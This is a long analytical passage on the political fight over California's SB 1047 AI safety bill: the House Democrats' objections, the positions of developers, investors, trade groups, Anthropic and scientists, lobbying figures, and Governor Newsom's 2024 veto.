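One lesser-known provision came closer to what she described. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This applied whether the customer was training models or running them, so a large company using a downloaded model could in principle have lost its rented computers, though few startups use that much computing power.

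Lofgren had a stronger argument about liability. She wrote that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused its model, and that developers would stop releasing weights in response. Gandhi replied that responsibility would pass to any other company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model.

Gandhi's answer was incomplete. The second company's fine-tuning also had to reach the bill's computing threshold. Most fine-tuning falls far short of that threshold, and below it the original developer kept its duties for the modified copy.

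But misuse alone would not have made the original developer liable. The state would have had to show that the developer had violated the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Under the bill, a harm counted as critical only if the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

SB 1047 would still have given companies a reason not to release model weights, as Lofgren feared. Once a company releases the weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, as it could if the model stayed on its own servers. It would therefore have had to be surer of the model's safety before release. Safety advocates regard this loss of control as a reason for caution about open weights. Lofgren cited a federal report from that July that recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. SB 1047 did not restrict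 the models then available, but it would have made some later releases legally riskier, and the August amendments did not remove that risk.

Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators and entrench their position. They wanted ways for small companies to comply safely with the same requirements. This is hard to reconcile with their concern for startups, which the $100 million threshold exempted altogether.

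### Whether companies would leave California

Lofgren warned that AI companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there.

Wiener called the threat that companies would leave California a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). He told Lofgren that similar predictions about the state's data privacy law had proved false. He said the duties would apply to a company that did business in California, so it could not avoid them by moving its headquarters. The final text did not exempt companies based elsewhere, since it defined developers by the models they trained.

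This was a good answer about headquarters but a weaker one about withheld models. Gandhi thought that no sensible company would give up California, which would be the world's fifth-largest economy if it were a country. But Meta had kept products out of the European Union, a much larger market. On Wiener's reading of the bill, though, a company could not have escaped it just by withholding a model from Californians. It would have had to stop doing business in the state altogether. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, quoted unnamed researchers at leading AI companies who dismissed the idea of an exodus, but neither prediction was tested because of the veto.

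### A subject for Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo said they had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption. They argued that AI was different because the federal interest was substantial. Only the federal government could negotiate international rules, they said, and Congress also had to consider competition with China.

Wiener replied that Congress had passed no major technology law in decades except the TikTok ban. He said he would prefer "one strong federal law" but did not expect it soon, according to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. Gandhi told the House members to write a federal law on the same risks if they thought states should not act. Congress could then override California's law.

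Under one section, SB 1047 would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and another section made an exception for conflicts with federal contracts. California's rules would have stopped applying as soon as Congress enacted conflicting ones, so the practical choice in 2024 was between a state law and no binding law for the time being.

Lofgren and Eshoo pointed to their own work as evidence that Congress was acting. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Science Committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. The federal programs they listed paid for research, coordinated agencies and produced voluntary guidance, but none required a company to test a model before releasing it.

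After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). But Republicans controlled the House, and their majority leader, Steve Scalise, had signaled in June that meaningful federal safety rules were unlikely, according to Obsolete. The members may have sincerely preferred federal law, but in 2024 that preference led to no regulation of these risks. Their later positions on preemption are a better test of whether it was sincere.

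### What they supported and what the amendments changed

From the start, Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. In the 19 August letter, she and Eshoo said CalCompute's funding remained unclear. They also welcomed a requirement added that month for companies to publish information about their safety practices, which they thought would make the risks of frontier models easier to see.

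The amendments met several of the House members' objections. The eight signers had written that developers could hardly "certify certain outcomes" for products that other people used. Changing the standard to "reasonable care" and removing the perjury penalty addressed much of that concern. The annual statement of compliance would also have had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail, so the executive signing it would not have been guaranteeing that the model was safe. The final definition of a shutdown made the fear of kill switches largely unfounded.

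The amended bill still had the same subject, relied on unsettled tests and regulated AI at state level. Developers could still have faced damages for releasing a dangerous model, whether or not they kept control of its weights.

The changes satisfied some other critics. Obsolete reported that Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now considered it "very reasonable", and that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the changes had further addressed his main concerns. Lofgren and Eshoo were willing to make companies disclose how they handled catastrophic risks and to protect employees who spoke up, but not to let California hold companies legally responsible for handling those risks badly.

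Soon after the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Pelosi and other members who had opposed the bill. The group urged them to pass the provisions they had praised, including whistleblower protection, as federal law, MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

### Expertise, party and geography

The House members said they opposed the bill because they knew the subject and found the evidence inadequate. Lofgren and Eshoo had worked on AI legislation for years. They said they had relied on Science Committee staff, who included scientists and engineers, and their second letter included an attached staff memo on the amendments. They were also willing to accept disclosure rules, which is consistent with a genuine disagreement about evidence, because someone who doubts that the danger is real can still reasonably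 support such rules.

Their mistakes count against this explanation. Lofgren wrote that she had "carefully reviewed" the bill, but she misdescribed the shutdown rule after the Assembly's staff had publicly explained it. At least one other informed Democrat, Ted Lieu of Los Angeles, who co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, did not sign the letter.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, also opposed SB 1047. His agreement with Lofgren and Pelosi is evidence against the party hypothesis. It fits the level-of-government explanation better, since all three served in Congress and wanted Congress to set the rules.

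But most of California's House Democrats shared that interest and took no part in the campaign. The explanation also doesn't account for London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener. She wrote an open letter calling for more work before legislation moved forward, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

Three of the eight signers, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, represented Silicon Valley, and the other five came from Sacramento and Southern California. Pelosi represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters. Geography may explain why Pelosi and the three Silicon Valley members paid attention to the bill, but it doesn't explain why they opposed it, since most Assembly members from the same places voted for it.

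Party faction doesn't explain the opposition any better. Khanna, a progressive who had co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, signed the same letter as Peters, a member of the business-friendly New Democrat Coalition.

### Donations, family ties and investments

The three signers from Silicon Valley, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, had the best-documented links to industry. Writing in The American Prospect, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely examined each member's 20 largest career contributors, using data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. Together, the three had received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies that belonged to industry groups opposed to the bill. The $4.2 million total was nearly half of what they had received from their top 20 contributors. Google, which lobbied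 against SB 1047, accounted for almost $1 million.

These figures show a long relationship with the industry, but they have limits. They include donations from companies' employees, many of whom were probably constituents, and some AI employees publicly supported the bill. They cover whole careers, which for Lofgren and Eshoo began in the 1990s, long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier models. They also leave out smaller contributors, so the industry's share of all the money the three raised would have been lower. Lovely gave no figures for the other five signers.

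Lofgren's daughter worked as a lawyer for Google. This drew attention in 2021, when Lofgren opposed a group of antitrust bills, and she said that her daughter's job did not affect her positions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Democrat Opponent Of Anti-Big Tech Bills*. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that a watchdog group asked Pelosi to negotiate Lofgren's recusal from antitrust oversight, and that Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren. Her opposition to SB 1047 was therefore consistent with her earlier record on technology companies. That record could come from conviction, from her ties to the companies or from both.

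Pelosi's household had a large financial interest in the industry. Her disclosure for 2023 listed between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The American Prospect reported that her husband, Paul Pelosi, bought about $2.4 million of Nvidia shares in June and July 2024 and sold about $2.1 million of Microsoft shares in July. Pelosi's spokesperson told Lovely that Pelosi owned no stocks herself and had no part in the transactions.

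Lovely also reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill, was the first to publish the eight members' letter, and that the letter repeated many of the industry's arguments. The partner's early access suggests some contact between the members' offices and the bill's opponents, but it does not show who wrote the letter. People who agree about a bill also often use the same arguments.

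The House members also influenced the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement in its letter to Newsom about the bill. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), published by the R Street Institute, also cited the House Democrats.

Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called the members' motives "transparent" and pointed to Google's donations. The donations, the family tie and the shares are on record, but the motive is an inference. The record fits the industry hypothesis well for Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. There is much less evidence for Peters, Cárdenas, Bera, Barragán and Correa, and a fair test would compare the donations they received with those received by the 31 House Democrats who stayed out of the dispute.

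### Pelosi and the contest for her seat

Pelosi may have had another motive for opposing the bill. Politico reported in August 2024 that Wiener was interested in her House seat and might one day run for it against her daughter, Christine Pelosi. KQED reported the same month that he was expected to run when Pelosi retired. Defeating Wiener's best-known bill, or making him look careless about the local economy, might have helped a rival for the seat.

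Pelosi rejected this in a radio interview with KQED on 29 August. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, adding that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

No public evidence connects Pelosi's statement to her daughter's prospects, but its timing and rarity made people suspicious. It appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat, according to The American Prospect. Three House colleagues from neighboring districts had already criticized the bill, and she named them in her statement, so she had an obvious reason to speak when she did. The rivalry also could not explain the eight signers' opposition, since they had no stake in the San Francisco seat.

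Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025) reported that Wiener entered the race for Pelosi's seat in October 2025, before she had said whether she would seek another term. His opponent in the November 2026 general election was Connie Chan, not Christine Pelosi, and he won, according to Citation Needed.

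## Companies, scientists and advocacy groups for and against

SB 1047 would have regulated only a few companies, and they disagreed about it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Their competitor Anthropic decided in August 2024 that it would probably do more good than harm, and Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, supported it. Investors and trade associations were much more united against it.

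Two coalitions formed in 2024, but they were not divided between the AI industry and safety advocates, as they should have been under the industry hypothesis. Each included people who would have been expected to join the other.

### The developers that opposed the bill

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company supported developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them (OpenAI 2024). Kwon argued that biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies understood better than California did. If states competed with the federal government for the few available experts, he wrote, both would end up with too few. He also feared that engineers would leave California. He thought states should work on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

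Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state's power to enforce them only to argue that the federal government should handle the subject. Kwon did not claim that OpenAI could not comply. He said OpenAI had endorsed three federal bills, which by his description would have supported a federal safety institute, shared research computing and AI education, none of which would have required OpenAI to test a model.

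Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In a June letter to Wiener, Meta policy executive Rob Sherman criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for making unrealistic demands of open-source developers (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

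The legal risk of releasing model weights mattered more for Meta than for OpenAI or Google. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times. OpenAI did not release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so that risk cannot explain its opposition.

The cost of compliance doesn't explain the companies' positions well either. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks much like the protocols in the bill. If companies had opposed the bill in proportion to the extra work, all three should have taken similar positions. For OpenAI and Google, the bill would mainly have added legal responsibility for following their frameworks and for the results. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech," thought this was the real reason for the backlash.

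### Investors and startups

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter against the bill in June. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed it. The signers warned that the bill could send software developers "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was wrong, because the bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, and an honest developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime. Wiener disputed the claim, and two months later he removed the perjury penalty.

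The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made investors' fullest case against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm, which managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would burden startups despite its $100 million threshold, because many AI startups had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to a company's total funding.

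The firm also named three existing models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, that had probably taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and predicted that the number of such models would soon triple. But this was the wrong threshold, because it applied to fine-tuning, and a new model had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered. The firm was right that more models would cross any fixed operation count as computing got cheaper, but a new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing alone would not have brought startups under the bill.

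Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument about fine-tuning. When the firm wrote its letter, the bill had no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, so a startup doing a very large amount of fine-tuning could not claim an exemption for spending less than a set amount. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum.

The firm's legal objections were harder to reconcile. It wrote that the bill violated the US Constitution because it burdened trade between states far more than it benefited California, but also that the bill would not apply to developers outside California, so developers could avoid it by moving. If the second claim was true, the burden on other states would have been smaller than the first implied.

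In public, the firm went further and said developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for certain dangerous purposes. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty. Lovely is a critic of the firm, but the bill's text supports him on this point.

The amendments of 15 August resolved several of the investors' objections, but they still opposed the bill. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association (2024) asked Newsom to veto it. After the veto, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", Roll Call reported. Given that wording, Andreessen probably objected to the idea behind the bill as well as its drafting.

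### Trade associations from left and right

The two main chambers of commerce also kept opposing the bill after the amendments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "premature" and thought they would duplicate federal work. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce urged Assembly members to vote no, arguing for a national approach and noting that many of its members had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. When it later asked Newsom for a veto, it still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), although the standard was by then reasonable care. It told him that no amendment could have fixed the bill.

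Eight organizations sent the governor a joint letter in late August, which NetChoice (2024) published. They described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum", and the list supports this. The Chamber of Progress, which calls itself center-left, signed alongside the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, which favor free markets, and NetChoice, a trade association that often sues states over internet laws. The other signers were the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Engine and the Context Fund.

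They thought the law should punish people who misuse AI and leave the development of models alone. They also called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical", quoting a study that found language models could not learn independently or acquire new skills, and so posed no existential threat. The study had little bearing on the bill, because a model that only repeats and combines what it learned in training might still help someone make a weapon.

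One of their practical objections, about how the bill measured training costs, was stronger. The bill used the "average market prices" of cloud computing, but large customers negotiate private discounts, so nobody knows exactly what the average is. A developer that expected to spend about $100 million might not have known whether the bill applied, although one that expected to spend $30 million or $300 million would have.

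The letter is evidence against the party hypothesis, since organizations with opposing politics made the same arguments. But they were less independent of each other than the phrase "ideological spectrum" suggests. The Chamber of Progress' members included Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) states that these companies have no vote on its positions. Even so, the views of a group that depends on technology companies for members are weak evidence of what the wider center-left thought.

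### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It agreed with the bill's premise, writing that existing models were mostly unable to cause a catastrophe but later ones probably would be able to, and that the market gave companies too little reason to prevent one.

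Anthropic's main objection was that the state could sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It doubted that anyone yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic thought a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse.

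It proposed to rely on deterrence instead:

1. A company that trained a model for more than $100 million would publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent.
3. If a catastrophe did occur and a defect in the plan had contributed to it, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

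This would have let companies learn as they went, but a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims, and the damages might exceed what the company could pay. Some safety advocates were uneasy. In a forum thread called *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, one reader called the passage on deterrence "particularly concerning".

Wiener accepted some of the requests on 15 August. The table compares the main ones with the final bill.

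| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Restrict enforcement before harm occurs | Partly met: penalties required harm or an imminent risk, but courts could still issue injunctions |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan | Met |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Met |
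| Have companies publish redacted safety plans | Met |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million |
| Drop the customer checks for large computing clusters | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not met: 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not met |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met |

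In July Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got everything on the list. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He said the company believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

Amodei still had reservations about the yearly audits. Auditors would have had to judge whether a company was taking "reasonable care", which might have brought back the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had wanted to avoid. He also thought the bill's supporters had caused much of the opposition by paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

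OpenAI and Anthropic sent their letters on the same day and agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Amodei accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks. But he expected models to be capable of serious misuse in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

He also answered critics, including the House Democrats, who thought the science was too new to base legal duties on. He agreed that safety testing was immature but saw that as partly a reason to pass the bill, because companies that had to write a safety plan, and might have to defend it in court, would invest more in finding out what worked.

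The letter fell short of an endorsement because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favored SB 1047, overstated Anthropic's position when it said the company had come out in support. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since the law would have made competitors adopt the kind of safety plan Anthropic already had. But that motive would have applied almost as strongly to OpenAI and Google, which opposed the bill.

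OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Their opposition is strong evidence against an argument the bill's opponents had often made, that it was an attempt by the largest AI companies to burden smaller rivals.

### The sponsors and their allies

The bill's three sponsoring groups had different reasons for supporting it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Teenagers founded Encode Justice to give young people a voice in AI policy. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wants the public to share in the benefits of AI. Astral Codex Ten called the group a "generic progressive nonprofit" outside the AI safety movement and said it contributed the idea of CalCompute.

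The coalition supporting the bill had grown much broader by September. After the veto, its sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed supporters in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). These included several large unions, the National Organization for Women, more than 70 academic researchers and over 180 artists. Y Combinator opposed the bill, but the list also included startups that developed or used AI, among them Imbue, Magic and Notion.

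Many of these allies cared more about other problems. When SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, first supported the bill, it seemed worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. After the veto, a spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that people were "already" experiencing the dangers of AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer, observed that some of the actors who signed a letter for the bill dismissed catastrophic risk altogether, and he thought they simply disliked AI. Ball opposed the bill, but Astral Codex Ten also suspected that the union would have supported almost any bill against AI.

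Elon Musk, who had moved to the right and fallen out with Newsom, supported the bill, as did the California Federation of Labor Unions. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, who supported Donald Trump, opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi. Party doesn't explain either pairing. The simple hypothesis that people with a business stake in AI opposed the bill explains Andreessen and Horowitz but not Musk, whose company xAI was building large models of its own.

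### Employees who disagreed with their companies

On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons, and thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and xAI's head of legal affairs both signed.

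The total makes the revolt look larger than it was. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that 37 of the 113 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind. The other 76 had left their companies or worked for ones that had not opposed it. The 37 were a tiny share of their companies' employees, but signing probably took more conviction for them than for anyone else on the list. Their signatures show that some of the people best placed to understand the technology, who also had a financial interest in it, thought the bill's demands were reasonable.

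Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), accused the company of choosing "to fearmonger and offer excuses". They contrasted this with Anthropic's requests for specific changes, though they disagreed with some of those.

Daniel Kokotajlo had also gone public with a safety complaint, saying that in 2022 Microsoft released an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He told The Markup that SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. In their long letters to lawmakers, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Anthropic, by contrast, openly asked to narrow them because it feared that employees could use them to leak trade secrets.

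### How the scientists divided

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 while LeCun opposed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also supported it. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, opposed it.

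Hinton and Ng disagreed partly about the danger and partly about what a law should regulate. According to the employees' statement, which Hinton signed, the most powerful models were themselves a source of danger, so testing had to begin with the companies that made them. Ng preferred rules for particular harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography. His approach suits harms that many people commit and the police can trace, but it works less well for a biological attack, because one more law will not deter someone planning mass murder.

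Li argued in an opinion article for Fortune that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation. She also feared that its shutdown rule would badly damage open-source AI, although by the time the legislature voted, the rule covered only copies under a developer's control. The eight House Democrats cited her article in their letter, and Pelosi described her as California's top AI academic.

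Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-weight models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models in August 2024 were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped devise, so Chinese developers were evidently catching up without the bill.

The split among these scientists fits what the industry hypothesis predicts. Several who opposed the bill had business interests in AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Among the bill's supporters, Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and Bengio and Russell worked mainly at universities.

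But a scientist who thinks AI is fairly safe is more likely to found or join an AI company, so the belief may have come before the financial interest. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also signed letters against the bill, and most academics have no startup. The scientists' division therefore somewhat supports the explanation based on evidence, because two of the three Turing Award winners would probably not have disagreed so completely with the third if the evidence had been clear in 2024.

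Amodei thought that experts differed over the bill because AI's rapid progress posed a real dilemma. It made rules seem urgent, but it also meant nobody could be sure which rules would still make sense a year or two later.

### Open-source developers and critics of present harms

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models. They supported the goal of responsible AI development and asked for changes to protect the open-source community. They wrote a week before the largest amendments, so their letter shows only what they thought of the earlier text.

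Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, still criticized SB 1047 after the veto. He told Roll Call that a developer might run all the proper safety tests and still be liable when someone else modified its model and caused harm. Like Lofgren, he overstated this risk. But Surman said that Mozilla was "not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite", and he wanted California to lead.

Open-source groups used many of Meta's arguments but did not share all its interests. Meta, a very large company, wanted to release frontier models on its own terms. The open-source nonprofits and researchers depended on such releases because they could not afford to train comparable models. They are hard to place on either side of the industry hypothesis because they accepted the case for regulation but still had something to lose from this bill.

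The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, is also hard to classify as for or against the bill. It took a "support if amended" position in March, and its letter first described the bill as a plan for CalCompute, a public resource (EFF 2024).

Critics concerned with AI's present harms were also divided over the bill. Some researchers who study discrimination by automated systems regard talk of human extinction as a distraction, and the House Democrats made a similar complaint. But the unions, whose members were worried about their jobs, supported the bill, as did parts of the socialist press. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the whole dispute to an industry that did not want regulation, especially liability.

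A person's view of present harms was therefore a poor guide to their position on SB 1047. Their position seems to have depended more on whether they saw the bill as a check on powerful companies or as a diversion from better laws.

### Lobbying and money

Google spent $10.7 million to influence California's government from July to September 2024, more than any other employer of lobbyists in the state. CalMatters traced most of the money to a campaign against bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news, not to SB 1047. Two groups that ran advertisements against the news bills received $9.75 million from Google. The California Taxpayers Association got $2.75 million of this, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association got the other $7 million.

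That leaves about $950,000 for everything else, and Google's report listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies. Google probably spent much less than $1 million on direct lobbying over SB 1047 that quarter. All lobbying in the state totaled nearly $168 million in the same period, according to CalMatters.

Other companies' figures have the same problem. Meta spent nearly $366,000 that quarter. In the first half of the year, Google and Meta together spent almost $800,000 on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times. California's reports did not break these totals down by bill, so nobody outside the companies can say how much went to SB 1047.

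Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, two weeks after the legislature had finished voting. The donations came too late to change any votes, though members may have expected the money.

Wiener had every reason to blame Google, but he did not think it had lobbied the legislature especially hard. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told CalMatters, adding that its efforts were "much more online and on social media". The American Edge Project, which Meta funded, spent more than $150,000 on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, the journalist Shakeel Hashim reported. Those advertisements opposed such laws in general, so they are even harder to attribute to the campaign against SB 1047.

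Companies could also gain influence through the people they hired. OpenAI employed its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, according to Transformer. The firm's founders backed Trump, but they needed a Democratic governor's attention, and Kinney, a Democrat, could get it.

Seven Assembly Democrats voted against SB 1047, and none voted against AB 2930, the bill on automated decision tools. Lobbying explains less of this difference than one might expect, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills, according to KQED. SB 1047 also faced a public campaign by investors and opposition from Pelosi and her colleagues, mostly after the Assembly had voted on AB 2930 in May. The difference may be due more to the campaign's timing and publicity than to how much the companies spent.

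Opponents of the bill answered complaints about industry money by saying that the safety advocates had rich backers too. They pointed to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation that funded the Center for AI Safety, and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as Goldman reported. They also accused Dan Hendrycks, the center's founder, of a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. He gave up the shares, worth about $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten.

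The reply is partly right, because the sponsors were not a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens and their funders wanted AI policy to change. But Goldman gave no amounts for the grants, and the $20 million was the value of Hendrycks's investment, not money he spent on the bill. The center also did technical research, so its full budget would overstate what the advocates spent on SB 1047, just as Google's $10.7 million overstates what Google spent against it.

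The funders also had different interests from the companies. A foundation that pays for safety research may gain influence if a law like SB 1047 passes, whereas Google or Meta could have been sued for damages.

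## Governor Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the bill because it covered AI models based on their size, regardless of where people used them, and in his view lacked an empirical basis.

### The argument of the veto message

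Newsom began by writing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry".

Both sides could use that figure. A law that harmed AI companies would hurt California more than any other state, but a California law would reach most of the companies that mattered. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same 32 companies when they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, noted that California's rules on carbon emissions and digital privacy had long influenced the rest of the country.

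Newsom also argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He gave no example, but the concern was reasonable. A model trained on genetic sequences needs far less computing power than a general chatbot, and someone might use it to design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for such models.

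This shows that some small models could be dangerous, but not that they were more dangerous than large ones. The bill also covered cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised AI systems, and the general abilities these require had mostly appeared first in the largest models. In any case, the danger from small models was a reason to regulate them as well as large ones. Biden's order added a lower threshold and kept the higher one, and the legislature could have done the same.

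Newsom also wanted a law that could adapt as the technology changed. SB 1047 was partly adaptable. A state agency could have changed its thresholds for computing operations but not its $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous new model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the bill until the legislature acted.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it instead applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was misleading about who had to comply, because the bill's duties fell mainly on the developer. A bank that used a covered model to sort its email would have had none. Newsom was right that the developer's duties would have been the same whether customers used the model for email or to help run a power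 grid. But one general model can do both, and a developer that releases the weights cannot know how each customer will use them.

Newsom's criteria suit AI systems that judge people, such as software that screens job applicants or hospital patients, but they work badly for weapons risks because the dangerous "deployment" might be one person asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Astral Codex Ten imagined al-Qaeda fine-tuning a Meta model for terrorism and asked whether anyone expected the group to comply with California regulations.

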